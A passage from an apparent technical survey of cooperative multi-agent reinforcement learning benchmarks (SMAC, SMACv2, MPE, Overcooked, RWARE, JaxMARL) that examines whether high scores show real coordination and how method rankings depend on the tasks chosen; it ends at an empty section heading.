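Hanabi is the cooperative exception, and researchers also use it as a benchmark on its own. Two to five players try to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, such as pointing out all the red cards in a partner's hand. Three wrongly played cards end the game. The best possible score is 25, one point for each card on the piles.

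Hanabi allows so few hints that a player who is told only that a card is red may have to guess from the timing that it is also safe to play. Partners who have trained together can agree on such meanings. Almost no other game in PettingZoo requires players to work out what a partner meant.

The **SISL** games include Pursuit, in which eight pursuers each see a 7-by-7 square. Multiwalker is the harder of the other two. Three robots carry a package together, and each controls its legs with continuous actions. They get a small reward for moving forward and a large penalty for dropping the package. A robot that learns to walk fast on its own will do poorly, because the package falls if the three don't keep pace.

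The Multi-Agent Particle Environments, now in the MPE2 package, were built for studying communication. The Farama Foundation classes five of the original tasks as adversarial and three as cooperative. In the cooperative task Simple Reference, two agents each have to reach a target landmark that only the other agent knows. The Farama Foundation's *Simple Reference* page lists ten possible messages. These have no meaning at the start, so the agents have to learn to send and interpret them at the same time. Version 1.0.0 added Collect Treasure, in which collectors pick up treasures and take them to the right depositor. According to the Farama Foundation, each treasure reappears at a random place after being collected.

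MAgent has by far the largest groups. In Battle, two armies of 81 soldiers fight on a grid, and each soldier sees only the cells near it. Soldiers on the same side are identical.

### Simple Spread, worked through

Simple Spread is MPE's standard cooperative task. Three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding, and agents and landmarks start at random positions. Each agent observes its own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents. The observation also includes entries for messages, but these are always zero because the agents don't send any.

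The code on the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* page has a shared part and an individual part. The reward of agent *i* at one step is

rᵢ = (1 − λ) · G + λ · Lᵢ.

G, the shared part of the reward, is minus the sum of the distances from each of the three landmarks to its nearest agent. Lᵢ is −1 times the number of agents that *i* is colliding with. The weight λ, called `local_ratio` in the code, is 0.5 by default. Each agent is a disc of radius 0.15, so two agents collide when their centres are less than 0.3 apart.

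Suppose agent A is at (0, 0), B at (0.2, 0) and C at (−0.5, 0.5). The distances are:

| Landmark | From A | From B | From C | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at (0, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 2, at (0.6, 0.3) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| 3, at (−0.5, 0.9) | 1.03 | 1.14 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The nearest distances add up to 1.2, so G = −1.2. A and B are 0.2 apart, so they collide and each has L = −1, while C has L = 0. A and B each receive 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.1, and C receives −0.6.

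The agents in this example also have to learn to split up the landmarks. Landmark 1 is the closest to both A and B. If each agent goes to its closest landmark, A and B collide there, landmark 2 stays uncovered, 0.6 from the nearest agent, and A and B each get −0.8 per step. If B goes to landmark 2 instead, every agent gets 0, the highest possible reward. B has to take account of A, but it can see where A is, so it does not need a message.

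The reward is a poor measure of how many landmarks the agents have covered. The program counts a landmark as covered when an agent is within 0.1 of it, so the count in the example is zero. If two agents stood exactly on two landmarks and the third landmark was 1.2 from the nearest agent, G would also be −1.2, but the count would be two.

Simple Spread is also not strictly cooperative by default, since A and C get different rewards. Researchers can make it strictly cooperative in at least two ways. They can set λ = 0, which gives all three agents −1.2 and removes the collision penalty, or they can give every agent the sum of the three rewards, which is −2.8 and depends heavily on collisions. Scores from these two versions are not comparable, although both are "cooperative Simple Spread".

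### The suites that researchers use beside PettingZoo

SMAC takes its battles from StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which one player normally commands an army. In SMAC, each agent controls one soldier, and a built-in program controls the enemy. An agent sees only a certain distance, and at each step it moves, stops or attacks a particular enemy. The smallest maps have two or three soldiers a side, and the largest puts 27 marines against 30. Some maps mix soldiers that shoot with soldiers that fight at close range. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) counts 23 tasks, whereas the original challenge had 14.

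In SMAC, good teams concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, and long-range soldiers step back between shots to stay out of reach. The team gets a dense reward for damage, kills and victory, while papers usually report the share of battles won. Each map starts with the same soldiers in the same places, but SMAC's successor, SMACv2, randomises both.

Google Research Football offers full eleven-a-side matches and short drills, such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. Each agent controls a player and chooses from 19 actions, including passes, shots and sprints. The reward is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. Goals are rare in early training, so the developers added an optional extra reward, earned more often, for bringing the ball closer to the opponent's goal.

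In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it, and each soup earns the team 20 points. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, and nothing happens by chance. The difficulty comes from the layout. In one of the five standard kitchens, one cook can reach the onions and plates and the other can reach the pot and the serving counter, so they have to divide the work and pass the onions and plates across a counter. In another, one cook could do everything alone, only more slowly, but the two are crowded together and mostly need to stay out of each other's way.

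Level-Based Foraging, the grid world with robots and items of different levels, normally places both at random. Its difficulty depends mainly on the levels. The robots hardly need each other if any one of them can collect every item alone, but if each item needs the whole team, no robot earns anything until all of them stand next to the same item and collect it at the same step. Other settings limit how far each robot can see.

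The robot warehouse, RWARE, has one of the sparsest rewards among these suites. Robots carry requested shelves to a workstation, and each robot sees only the cells directly around it. To earn its first point, a robot has to find a requested shelf, pick it up and deliver it. It then has to return the shelf to an empty spot before it can deliver another. The robots can each do this alone, so the main difficulties are finding the reward at all and not blocking the narrow aisles.

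Multi-agent MuJoCo adapts single-agent tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator, such as making a simulated cheetah with six joints run. The multi-agent version gives three joints each to two agents, or one joint to each of six agents, and all of them share a reward for running fast without wasting effort. Actions are continuous. The agents depend on one another because the cheetah's joints must work together for it to run, but researchers choose how to divide the joints among agents. Hu and colleagues class the suite as fully observed, although researchers can also limit each agent to observing its own and nearby joints.

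### What faster rewrites change

SMAC and Google Research Football run on ordinary processors, while the neural networks train on graphics processors. The computer has to keep moving observations and actions between the two, and the simulation often takes more time than the learning. Writing both the environment and the network in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs for graphics processors, avoids these delays because thousands of copies of the environment can run on the same chip as the network.

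JaxMARL, by Alexander Rutherford and colleagues, collects such rewrites. It includes versions of MPE, Overcooked and Hanabi, a battle simulator called SMAX, and MaBrax, which is similar to multi-agent MuJoCo.

The main benefit of a fast simulator is that researchers can do more runs. They can use more than the five seeds that Papoudakis and colleagues used, add more tasks, and tune settings separately for each task. A fast simulator doesn't ensure that they will do so. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) presents a JAX battle simulator that runs many battles in parallel on one graphics processor, but it also averages its results over five seeds.

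A simulator's speed advantage also depends on the experiment. JAX has to compile a program before running it, and SMAX needs a new compilation for each new scenario. Lee and colleagues found TABX much faster than SMAX over 100 randomly generated scenarios, including compilation time, because TABX can change scenarios without recompiling. When they kept one scenario fixed, TABX was sometimes slower than SMAX because its rules take more computation at each step.

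Rewriting a benchmark can also change its tasks. SMAX imitates SMAC's battles but uses its own physics and scripted opponents instead of running StarCraft II, so a SMAX result can't be treated as a SMAC result, even for a battle with the same number and types of units.

Soldiers in TABX, unlike those in SMAX, see only a fan-shaped area in front of them and have to turn to look elsewhere. They also don't choose a target, and an attack hits whatever enemy stands in a zone ahead of them. Lee and colleagues compared the two environments on matched scenarios and found that learning proceeded in qualitatively different ways. It is not clear from this comparison which of the rules made the difference.

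### Which combinations are rare

The table gives typical values for each suite. Individual tasks can differ, and many settings are adjustable.

| Suite | Agents | Reward | How often | What an agent sees | Randomness | Agents alike? | Messages | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 2–4 | mostly opposed | varies | whole screen | none by default | mostly | no | discrete |
| Butterfly | 2–20 | shared, or per kill | dense, or per kill | varies by game | random start | only in Pistonball | no | both |
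| Classic, without Hanabi | mostly 2 | opposed | mostly at the end | board, or own cards | shuffled cards | yes | no | discrete |
| SISL | 3–8 | for joint success | varies | nearby area | random start | yes | no | both |
| MPE | 2–6 | mixed | dense | most positions | random start | in some tasks | in some tasks | both |
| MAgent | over 100 | teams opposed | varies | nearby cells | varies | mostly | no | discrete |
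| SMAC | 2–27 | shared | dense | within sight range | fixed start | depends on map | no | discrete |
| Google Research Football | 2–22 | shared in a team | sparse, or denser | whole pitch | some in play | mostly | no | discrete |
| Hanabi | 2–5 | shared | per card | all cards but its own | shuffled cards | yes | limited hints | discrete |
| Overcooked | 2 | shared | per soup | whole kitchen | none | yes | no | discrete |
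| Level-Based Foraging | 2 or more | individual, often made shared | sparse | whole grid or nearby | random start | levels differ | no | discrete |
| RWARE | 2–4 | individual or shared | very sparse | adjacent cells | random start and requests | yes | no | discrete |
| Multi-agent MuJoCo, MaBrax | 2 or more | shared | dense | all or nearby joints | slight, at start | joints differ | no | continuous |

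Accounts of what agents can see are inconsistent for some suites. Hu and colleagues list SISL as fully observed, but agents in Pursuit, one of its tasks, have only a 7-by-7 view.

Hidden information about teammates is central to only a few tasks, such as Hanabi and Simple Reference, but Hanabi has at most five identical players and Simple Reference has two agents. SMAC has different types of soldiers with limited sight, but every battle on a given map starts the same way. RWARE has random starts and a very narrow view, but its robots are identical and can work largely on their own. Hu and colleagues note that suites with more than 100 agents often lack different types of agents. MAgent's Combined Arms is a partial exception, since each army has both close-range and long-range soldiers.

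Few tasks combine many agents, random starts, unequal roles and teammates who each know something the others need. Rescue crews with different equipment searching a large area would face all of these difficulties at once. A method that does well on Hanabi, SMAC and RWARE has handled several of them separately, which is weak evidence that it could handle them together.

Researchers can add some of the missing properties by changing a setting, but this does not necessarily make the task harder in the intended way. For example, MPE2 now lets them limit how many agents and landmarks each agent sees in Simple Spread. The Farama Foundation notes that the task is generally still solvable, because agents can learn to cover nearby landmarks without knowing about the rest.

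## Does a high score show that agents have learned to coordinate?

By 2022, the best methods won nearly every battle on most SMAC maps, and researchers often took this as evidence that their agents could coordinate. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) then trained soldiers that received no observations of the battle. On several maps, these soldiers won as often as soldiers with normal observations.

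### Winning battles with a clock

The soldiers in this experiment received only the current time step and their own identity. Their policy was therefore open-loop, meaning that it could only play back a sequence of actions and could not react to what happened. Ellis and colleagues compared it with a closed-loop policy, which received the time step and the usual observations. They trained both kinds with MAPPO and QMIX, using three seeds and making the full state available during training. They tried open-loop QMIX only on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

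The map names list the units. For example, 2s3z has two stalkers and three zealots on each side, and 5m_vs_6m has five marines against six.

| How the open-loop policies did | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO did as well as with observations | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| MAPPO won often, but much less often than with observations | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well | 2c_vs_64zg |
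| Neither method learned a good policy | 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor |

Across all the maps, open-loop policies did significantly worse than closed-loop ones, but they failed completely on only four. The enemy has more soldiers on all four, which probably leaves less room for error. This can't be the whole explanation, because the enemy also has more soldiers on 27m_vs_30m, where open-loop policies didn't fail completely.

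A fixed sequence of actions can win a battle, as memorised moves can win in the 11-by-11 foraging task, because the episodes hardly vary. If a battle always starts in the same state and the same joint action in a given state always has the same result, the sequence of joint actions determines every later state, so replaying the best possible team's actions would produce the same return. Agents might use observations to find a good sequence, but they would not need them to carry it out.

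SMAC is not fully deterministic because, according to *JaxMARL* (2023), StarCraft II carries out the units' actions in a random order. But each map's starting positions never change, so a sequence of actions that won once will often win again.

The open-loop soldiers also got information from SMAC's action mask, which Ellis and colleagues left on. The mask allows a soldier to attack an enemy only when that enemy is within range, so a soldier that strongly favours attacking enemy 3 will start shooting as soon as enemy 3 is in range, without observing it. The results may therefore overstate how well soldiers would do by replaying a fixed sequence of actions.

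In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues recorded thousands of battles played by trained QMIX teams. They then trained a new network to predict the teams' Q-values from the recordings with some of the information hidden. When they hid every feature of the soldiers and enemies, the network could still use the time step. Its error peaked at about 15% of the average Q-value and was 5–10% for most of the episode.

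This shows that trained teams go through much the same situations in every battle. It is weaker evidence that they don't need observations, because two actions may differ in value by less than the prediction error, and the choice between them could still decide the battle. The open-loop win rates are more direct evidence of that.

Winning on these maps still takes some coordination, because the soldiers have to find a joint plan that works, and Ellis and colleagues accept that such plans can be hard to discover. But a high win rate on 2s3z does not show that a soldier would change its behaviour if a partner did something unexpected or the battle started differently.

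### Hidden information that matters

SMAC's soldiers see only a limited distance, so the task is formally partially observable. Ellis and colleagues argue that this limit makes little difference and propose a stricter condition, meaningful partial observability. Under this condition, one agent must observe something relevant to another agent's current or future action that the other agent does not know and cannot infer.

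The condition excludes three kinds of hidden information: facts that are irrelevant to the task, such as the health of an enemy that nobody will fight; facts that an agent can work out for itself, such as the speed of a partner it has watched for two steps; and facts that no agent can observe, and so none can pass on. Hanabi meets the condition because each player needs to know their own cards, which only the other players can see.

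The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) mostly does not test whether agents can coordinate when each sees only part of the battlefield. Each unit can see further than it can shoot, so it sees every enemy it could attack. The two sides also start close together, so finding the enemy takes little effort. A team can do well if each unit moves forward and attacks what it sees. If agents can win knowing only how much time has passed, they do not need their observations, and hiding part of them cannot make the task harder.

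SMACv2 is the redesign that Ellis and colleagues proposed. It makes three changes to the battles:

- The environment draws each team at random from three types of soldier, with a fixed probability for each type. In battles with equal numbers, both sides get the same soldiers.
- Soldiers start in random positions. Either the enemy's positions mirror the team's, or the team starts in the centre with enemies on the diagonals around it.
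- Each type of soldier has its own sight and attack range, based on the real values in StarCraft II. The original SMAC used one range for all types.

There are 15 maps, five for each of StarCraft's three races. The largest has 20 soldiers against 23.

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, QPLEX (another value-decomposition method), MAPPO, IPPO and an open-loop policy on these maps, with three seeds each. The open-loop policy did not learn to play well on any map. The other methods won roughly half their battles when the sides were equal, and very few when the enemy had extra soldiers. IPPO did almost exactly as well as MAPPO, so the central critic added little.

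The SMACv2 paper also repeated the prediction experiment. Hiding all the features raised the prediction error by at least 12% of the average Q-value on the SMACv2 maps tested, compared with at most 7% on any SMAC map. Together, the tests are good evidence that agents in SMACv2 need their observations, but not that they need information from each other, since each soldier could react to what it sees regardless of what its partners know.

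Ellis and colleagues designed the extended partial observability challenge, in which six soldiers face five enemies. The first soldier to see an enemy can keep seeing it as usual. For each of the other soldiers, a single random draw decides whether they will be able to see that enemy, with probability *p* that they will. In the recommended setting *p* is 0, so the other soldiers can never see the enemy, even at close range, and have to infer where it is from the first soldier's behaviour.

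This version also removes the mask on attacks, because agents could otherwise use it to detect hidden enemies. With the mask in place, hiding enemies made little difference to the results.

When all soldiers could see all enemies in range (*p* = 1), QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps. They struggled to reach even modest win rates with *p* = 0 and did hardly better with *p* = 0.5. The hidden information therefore matters for winning, but it is unclear how much of the loss agents could recover by signalling to each other, because nobody knows the best possible win rate with *p* = 0. A team that cannot see most enemies might lose often even with excellent coordination.

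### Agents that predict each other without looking

Because SMAC's battles are so similar, agents can ignore their observations. Agents can also make a task predictable themselves by settling on habits. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small environment, the Prediction Game, to study this.

In one four-agent game, each agent chooses an action at every step and guesses what the other three are choosing. It observes the previous actions of its two neighbours. All four share one reward, which depends on how accurate the guesses are. The game seems to test only whether agents can model their teammates.

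The team trained agents with IPPO, using ten seeds and a separate network for each agent. Only some of the networks had a memory. Other agents were blind, meaning they received no observations, not even the time step or their own past actions, and could learn only from the reward.

| Score | Memory | No memory | Memory, blind | No memory, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents that trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
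| Two of them replaced by fixed partners | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the others because the agents being predicted were learning too. If one agent always plays action 2 and another always plays action 0, their partners only need to learn two constant guesses. The agents that could see used much the same shortcut, since their actions had little statistical connection to their observations or memory.

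The second row shows the scores after the team replaced two of the trained agents with rule-based partners, which repeat one action for a few steps and then move on to the next, for example 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. Every type of agent lost about half its score, and agents with observations and memory did little better than blind ones. The agents with observations and memory could have noticed that a neighbour was behaving differently, but training had given them no reason to do so.

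The drop is unsurprising, because none of these agents had ever met a partner that changed its action in cycles. A third experiment is more informative. The team trained new agents from scratch with two of the fixed partners. These partners started each episode at a random point in their cycle, so no convention could work with them. Agents with memory now learned to predict them well, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The agents' actions also depended much more on their observations and, in networks with memory, on that memory.

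The learning method was the same in all three experiments, so the task determined whether agents learned to watch their partners. The Prediction Game is a toy game whose rules reward arbitrary habits unusually well. It shows that agents that ignore each other can get near-perfect scores, but not how often this happens in the benchmarks that researchers use.

In the same paper, Tessera and colleagues found one such case in MaBrax, the suite of simulated robots, where blind agents earned substantial returns on a number of tasks. This test is stricter than the one on SMAC because these agents did not have the time step either. A blind agent without memory has the same input at every step, so it cannot replay a sequence of actions. Some of the return on these tasks is therefore available to agents that do not respond to the robot's movements or to each other, so it makes sense to compare a method's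 score with what blind agents earn instead of with zero.

### An audit of 37 tasks

In 2026, Tessera and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in 37 tasks from MPE, SMAX, MaBrax, Hanabi, Overcooked and OvercookedV2, a redesign of Overcooked that hides some information from each cook. The SMAX tasks include nine maps based on SMAC and three based on SMACv2.

They trained IPPO and MAPPO with ten seeds on each task, both with and without memory, and tuned the settings separately for each task. On the original Overcooked, where both cooks see everything, they used only IPPO. They then examined the finished policies with six diagnostics:

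| Diagnostic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Memory–reactive gap | how much more return agents with memory earn than agents without |
| History–action relevance | how much an agent's past helps to predict its action, beyond its current observation |
| Observation–action relevance | how much an agent's current observation tells about its action |
| Private information flow | how much one agent's past and observation help to predict another's action, beyond what the other agent has seen and done |
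| Action–action coupling | how strongly two agents' actions at the same step are connected, beyond what their current observations explain |
| Directed action information | how much one agent's past helps to predict another's present action, beyond the other's own past |

All the measures except the memory–reactive gap come from information theory. The entropy H(A) measures how uncertain an action is. It is one bit for a choice between two equally likely actions and zero for an action that is certain. The mutual information between two variables is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

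Write τᵢ for what agent *i* has seen and done up to the previous step, Oᵢ for its current observation and Aᵢ for its action. The private information flow from agent *i* to agent *j* is

PIF(i→j) = I(τᵢ, Oᵢ ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ) = H(Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ) − H(Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ, τᵢ, Oᵢ).

The first term is the uncertainty about *j*'s action that remains when we know everything *j* has seen and done. The second is what remains when we also know everything *i* has seen and done. If the first is 1 bit and the second is 0.9 bits, the flow is 0.1 bits. Tessera and colleagues divide the flow by the first term, which gives 10% in this example.

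These estimates are often above zero even when there is no connection, because the sample is limited. For comparison, the team shuffled the order of each agent's actions within every episode and recalculated the diagnostics. They counted a property as present if the real value was higher than the average for the shuffled data. For memory, they also required that agents with memory earn significantly more return than agents without.

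| Suite | Tasks | Memory helps | Teammate's information helps to predict actions | Coupling at the same step | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, V1 maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, V2 maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| **All** | **37** | **16 (43.2%)** | **26 (70.3%)** | **24 (64.9%)** | **30 (81.1%)** |

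Memory raised the return in 16 of the 37 tasks, although the actions of trained agents showed some connection with their past in all 37. In the other 21, agents that reacted only to the current observation did about as well as agents with memory, or better. MPE was the only suite in which every task met all four criteria, and it contributed only three tasks.

The three MPE tasks also show how much the task affects what the same method learns. In Speaker–Listener, one agent sees the goal but cannot move, and must guide the other using three possible messages. Of the three tasks, this is where memory helped most and where one agent's past most strongly influenced the other's actions. In Simple Reference, the agents can choose from ten messages and repeat the goal at every step, so their actions were least connected to their past.

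Simple Spread had the highest private information flow, which is odd because each agent sees where all the others are. An agent does not see how fast its partners are moving, but with memory it can work that out from two successive positions. If that is what memory contributes here, Simple Spread meets the audit's criteria but not the stricter condition that an agent must be unable to infer the hidden information.

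In a modest check on only two tasks, Tessera and colleagues tested one of the diagnostics against behaviour by adding noise to agents' observations. As they expected, the score dropped more in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference, because actions in Simple Spread depend more on the current observation.

### What the audit can establish

Memory helped on all nine of SMAX's V1 maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, where open-loop soldiers had matched full ones in SMAC. But the audit does not show whether agents used memory to keep track of hidden enemies or to count time steps and play back a sequence of actions. The second is possible because the V1 maps have fixed starting positions and an agent with memory can count the steps. The list of observations in *JaxMARL* does not include the time step, so an agent without memory can tell how far the battle has progressed only from what it sees.

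On private information, V1 and V2 maps both scored 67%, which was six of nine maps for V1 and two of three for V2. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have achieved its aim of making hidden information matter more. With only three V2 maps, though, a different result on one of them would have moved the V2 score by 33 percentage points.

The V2 maps also lack the feature that Ellis and colleagues introduced for this purpose, which was hiding enemies from soldiers. SMACv2 does this only in its extended challenge, and *JaxMARL* describes random soldiers and positions for the V2 maps but no hidden enemies. SMAX uses StarCraft II's real sight ranges on V1 maps, so these maps already include one of SMACv2's changes. Comparing the equal scores is therefore a weak test of SMACv2's random teams and positions, and it does not test the restricted sight.

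A more general problem is that private information flow should be zero in every task if calculated exactly. Each agent chooses its action from its own past, its own observation and a random draw. Once we know everything agent *j* has seen and done, nothing agent *i* knows can improve our prediction of *j*'s next action, unless information reaches *j* by another route, such as a mask on illegal actions. This holds even when *i* knows something *j* needs, because *j* cannot act on it until it appears in *j*'s own observations.

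Most of the positive values probably come from approximation. Tessera and colleagues represent an agent's past by its network's memory, or by a short window of recent steps for agents without memory, and estimate the quantities from a limited sample. Agents in the same task often have overlapping observations. If the estimate does not fully account for what *j* saw, part of *j*'s reaction to its own observations will look like information that only *i* had. Shuffling doesn't correct for this because it also breaks the link between *j*'s actions and *j*'s observations.

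The published values for history–action relevance suggest that such errors can be large. A network without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone, so its true value is zero. But on MaBrax's ant task, the estimate was 0.46 for IPPO without memory and 0.02 for IPPO with memory.

The 70.3% figure is safer to read as the share of tasks in which one agent's experience had a detectable statistical association with another's actions, not the share in which agents needed information from their teammates. Tessera and colleagues have one argument for a stronger reading: the share rose from 20% in Overcooked to 82% in OvercookedV2, where the designers deliberately hid information. This is encouraging, but the association could also appear in any of four combinations of method and memory in the OvercookedV2 tasks, compared with two in the Overcooked tasks.

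This matters because the team based each task's verdict on the highest value over all agents and all combinations of method and memory. They describe this choice as conservative, which is true for a verdict of "absent", which means that no agent in any combination showed the property. But it is lenient for a verdict of "present", since one agent in one combination is enough.

The threshold is also lenient. A value counts if it exceeds the mean of the shuffled versions, and *dec-pomdp-diagnostics*, the software the team released with the audit, applies the same rule. If a property were absent, an estimate would still exceed that mean about half the time by chance, and at least one of four independent attempts would do so about 15 times in 16. The real attempts are not independent, and 11 tasks failed the test for private information, so chance can't explain all the results. A stricter rule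 would require the real value to exceed, for example, 95% of the shuffled ones.

Some of the "present" verdicts are also based on tiny effects. All five Overcooked layouts are classed as showing coupling at the same step, but the values are only 0.01 to 0.02, or 1–2% of the remaining uncertainty about an action. Tessera and colleagues warn against treating the diagnostics as pass-or-fail tests and say that borderline cases need caution.

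The memory–reactive gap avoids most of these problems because it compares returns directly. It is the audit's best evidence that many benchmark scores do not depend on agents' memory. But it measures only what IPPO and MAPPO learned on these tasks, and another method might learn to use memory where they did not.

### When memory brings no gain

Hanabi shows why it matters whether a result reflects the task or the method. In their 2025 paper, Tessera and colleagues found that IPPO agents scored almost the same with or without memory in the two-player game. They concluded that Hanabi rewards the use of observations but can be solved with no notion of history. In the 2026 audit, they again found little difference (a median of 0.28 points out of a maximum of 25, which was not statistically significant), but described it as a failure of IPPO and MAPPO to use memory.

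Two explanations fit the result. The current observation may contain everything a player needs. The 2025 paper notes that its agents could see the whole discard pile, and that a version with less information might require memory. Or the past may contain useful clues that these methods did not learn to interpret, such as why a partner hinted at one card and not another three turns ago. Comparing the same method with and without memory can't show which explanation is right. If another method's agents used memory to score well above the best memoryless agents on the same observations, that would rule out the first.

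The same caution applies to the audit's finding that private information flow is absent in Hanabi. None of the four combinations showed it, but that result reflects the measurement and the policies these methods learned. It does not show that Hanabi players can do without each other's information, since the game is one of the clearest cases where hidden information matters.

Low returns are also ambiguous. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent's inability to act well on its own. They point out that the total reward does not distinguish the two. If two agents in Simple Spread leave a landmark uncovered, they may both have headed for the same landmark, or one of them may never have learned to steer.

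Gross and colleagues propose comparing the agents' predictions of return. Agents trained on one shared reward should roughly agree on how much return a situation will bring, so if one agent's best Q-value is 100 and its partner's is 20, at least one estimate is wrong. Gross and colleagues used such disagreements at the start of an episode to choose which starting positions to test in four environments, including Simple Spread and Speaker–Listener. In most configurations, this found more low-scoring episodes than choosing positions at random or with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising positions.

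The experiment still defines failure as a return below a threshold, so, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge, it shows that disagreement predicts low scores but not that incompatible choices cause them. Disagreement is also harder to interpret when agents have different information. In Speaker–Listener, only the speaker knows the goal at the start, so the two agents can reasonably expect different returns even if they cooperate perfectly.

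## Does the best method depend on which environments are chosen?

In cooperative MARL, the ranking of methods changes from one environment to the next, and often between tasks in the same environment. Papoudakis and colleagues found this in 2020 when they ran nine methods on 25 tasks, and a 2025 comparison of eleven methods had the same result. It is harder to tell how much of the change comes from the methods themselves, because every score also depends on the settings, the length of training and the form of the agents' observations.

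### Nine methods on 25 tasks

Papoudakis and colleagues tested the six methods that recur in most comparisons, along with IA2C, MADDPG and COMA. IA2C is MAA2C without the central critic. MADDPG and COMA are older methods whose central critics also take the agents' actions as input.

Four of the nine methods (IQL, VDN, QMIX and MADDPG) are off-policy, meaning they store past episodes and train on them repeatedly. The other five are on-policy. They train only on fresh data from the current policy and then discard it, so they need more steps. Papoudakis and colleagues gave the on-policy methods ten times as many steps (20 million against 2 million in the particle world and foraging, and 40 million against 4 million in SMAC and the warehouse). They considered this fair because on-policy training is not generally slower in wall-clock time when the simulator is reasonably fast.

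MAPPO had the best overall record, with high returns on the vast majority of tasks. QMIX also did well almost everywhere except in the warehouse, where it learned practically nothing. The independent learners did respectably, and COMA and MADDPG were usually near the bottom. This ranking hides large differences between environments:

| Task | MAPPO | MAA2C | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey chase (MPE) | 18.52 | 19.95 | **31.18** |
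| MMM2 (SMAC) | 17.78 | 10.37 | **18.40** |
| Foraging, 15-by-15 grid, 4 robots, 5 items | 0.70 | **0.95** | 0.25 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | **49.42** | 32.50 | 0.30 |

On the chase, the 95% confidence intervals of QMIX and MAPPO do not overlap, and in the warehouse MAPPO's return was more than 150 times QMIX's. Across all 25 tasks, seven of the nine methods, all but COMA and MADDPG, had the sole highest score at least once. On five of the tasks, all versions of a simple two-player matrix game, the nine methods earned practically the same return.

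Papoudakis and colleagues attributed QMIX's failure in the warehouse to the environment's sparse rewards. QMIX has to learn how much each agent contributes to the team's value, and it has little to learn from when that value is almost always zero.

### Eleven methods on 21 tasks

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which a team based mainly at the University of Piraeus presented in 2025, covers a different set of environments. The Piraeus team left out SMAC and football, because in both the agents fight a scripted opponent, and chose tasks in which the agents only have to work with each other. They ran 21 tasks:

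- three PettingZoo games with image observations (Pistonball, Cooperative Pong and Entombed Cooperative, an Atari game in which two players move through a maze that keeps changing)
- three Overcooked kitchens
- two Pressure Plate tasks, in which agents stand on plates to open doors for each other
- Simple Spread with four, five and eight agents
- seven foraging tasks and three warehouse tasks.

The eleven methods were QMIX, MAPPO, MAA2C, COMA, QPLEX, HAPPO (a relative of MAPPO), MAT-DEC (which uses a transformer) and four that add a mechanism for exploration. The team trained each with five seeds and reported the average return of the best policy with a 75% confidence interval, which is narrower than the usual 95% interval.

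This comparison differs from the 2020 one in two ways. Every method got the same number of steps on a given task, from 5 million in PettingZoo to 100 million in two of the kitchens, whereas in 2020 the on-policy methods got ten times as many as the off-policy ones. The team also did not tune the methods for each environment. They used the default settings of a common software package for QMIX, MAPPO, MAA2C and COMA, and the settings from the original papers for the rest. They justified this with preliminary runs in which tuning made no significant difference.

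QMIX and MAPPO change places between PettingZoo and the large foraging grids:

| Task | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pistonball | **991.59** | 990.71 |
| Cooperative Pong | **199.57** | 13.22 |
| Entombed Cooperative | **8.00** | 6.61 |
| Foraging, 20-by-20 grid, 5 robots | 0.01 | **0.57** |
| Foraging, 25-by-25 grid, 8 robots | 0.02 | **0.41** |
| Foraging, 30-by-30 grid, 7 robots | 0.06 | **0.57** |

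On an 8-by-8 foraging grid, QMIX scored 0.94 and MAPPO 0.64. The ranking can also change within one environment. In the Overcooked kitchen where two cooks share one small room, MAPPO scored 280 and QMIX zero. In the kitchen where each cook has a separate area, QMIX scored 300 and MAPPO 0.3, although QMIX's interval of ±300 suggests that some runs succeeded and others failed completely.

MAPPO had the higher average return on 14 of the 21 tasks and QMIX on the other seven, which come from PettingZoo, foraging and Overcooked. A paper could report only those seven, with correct numbers, and show QMIX ahead on every task across three different environments.

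### Was it the method that failed at Pong?

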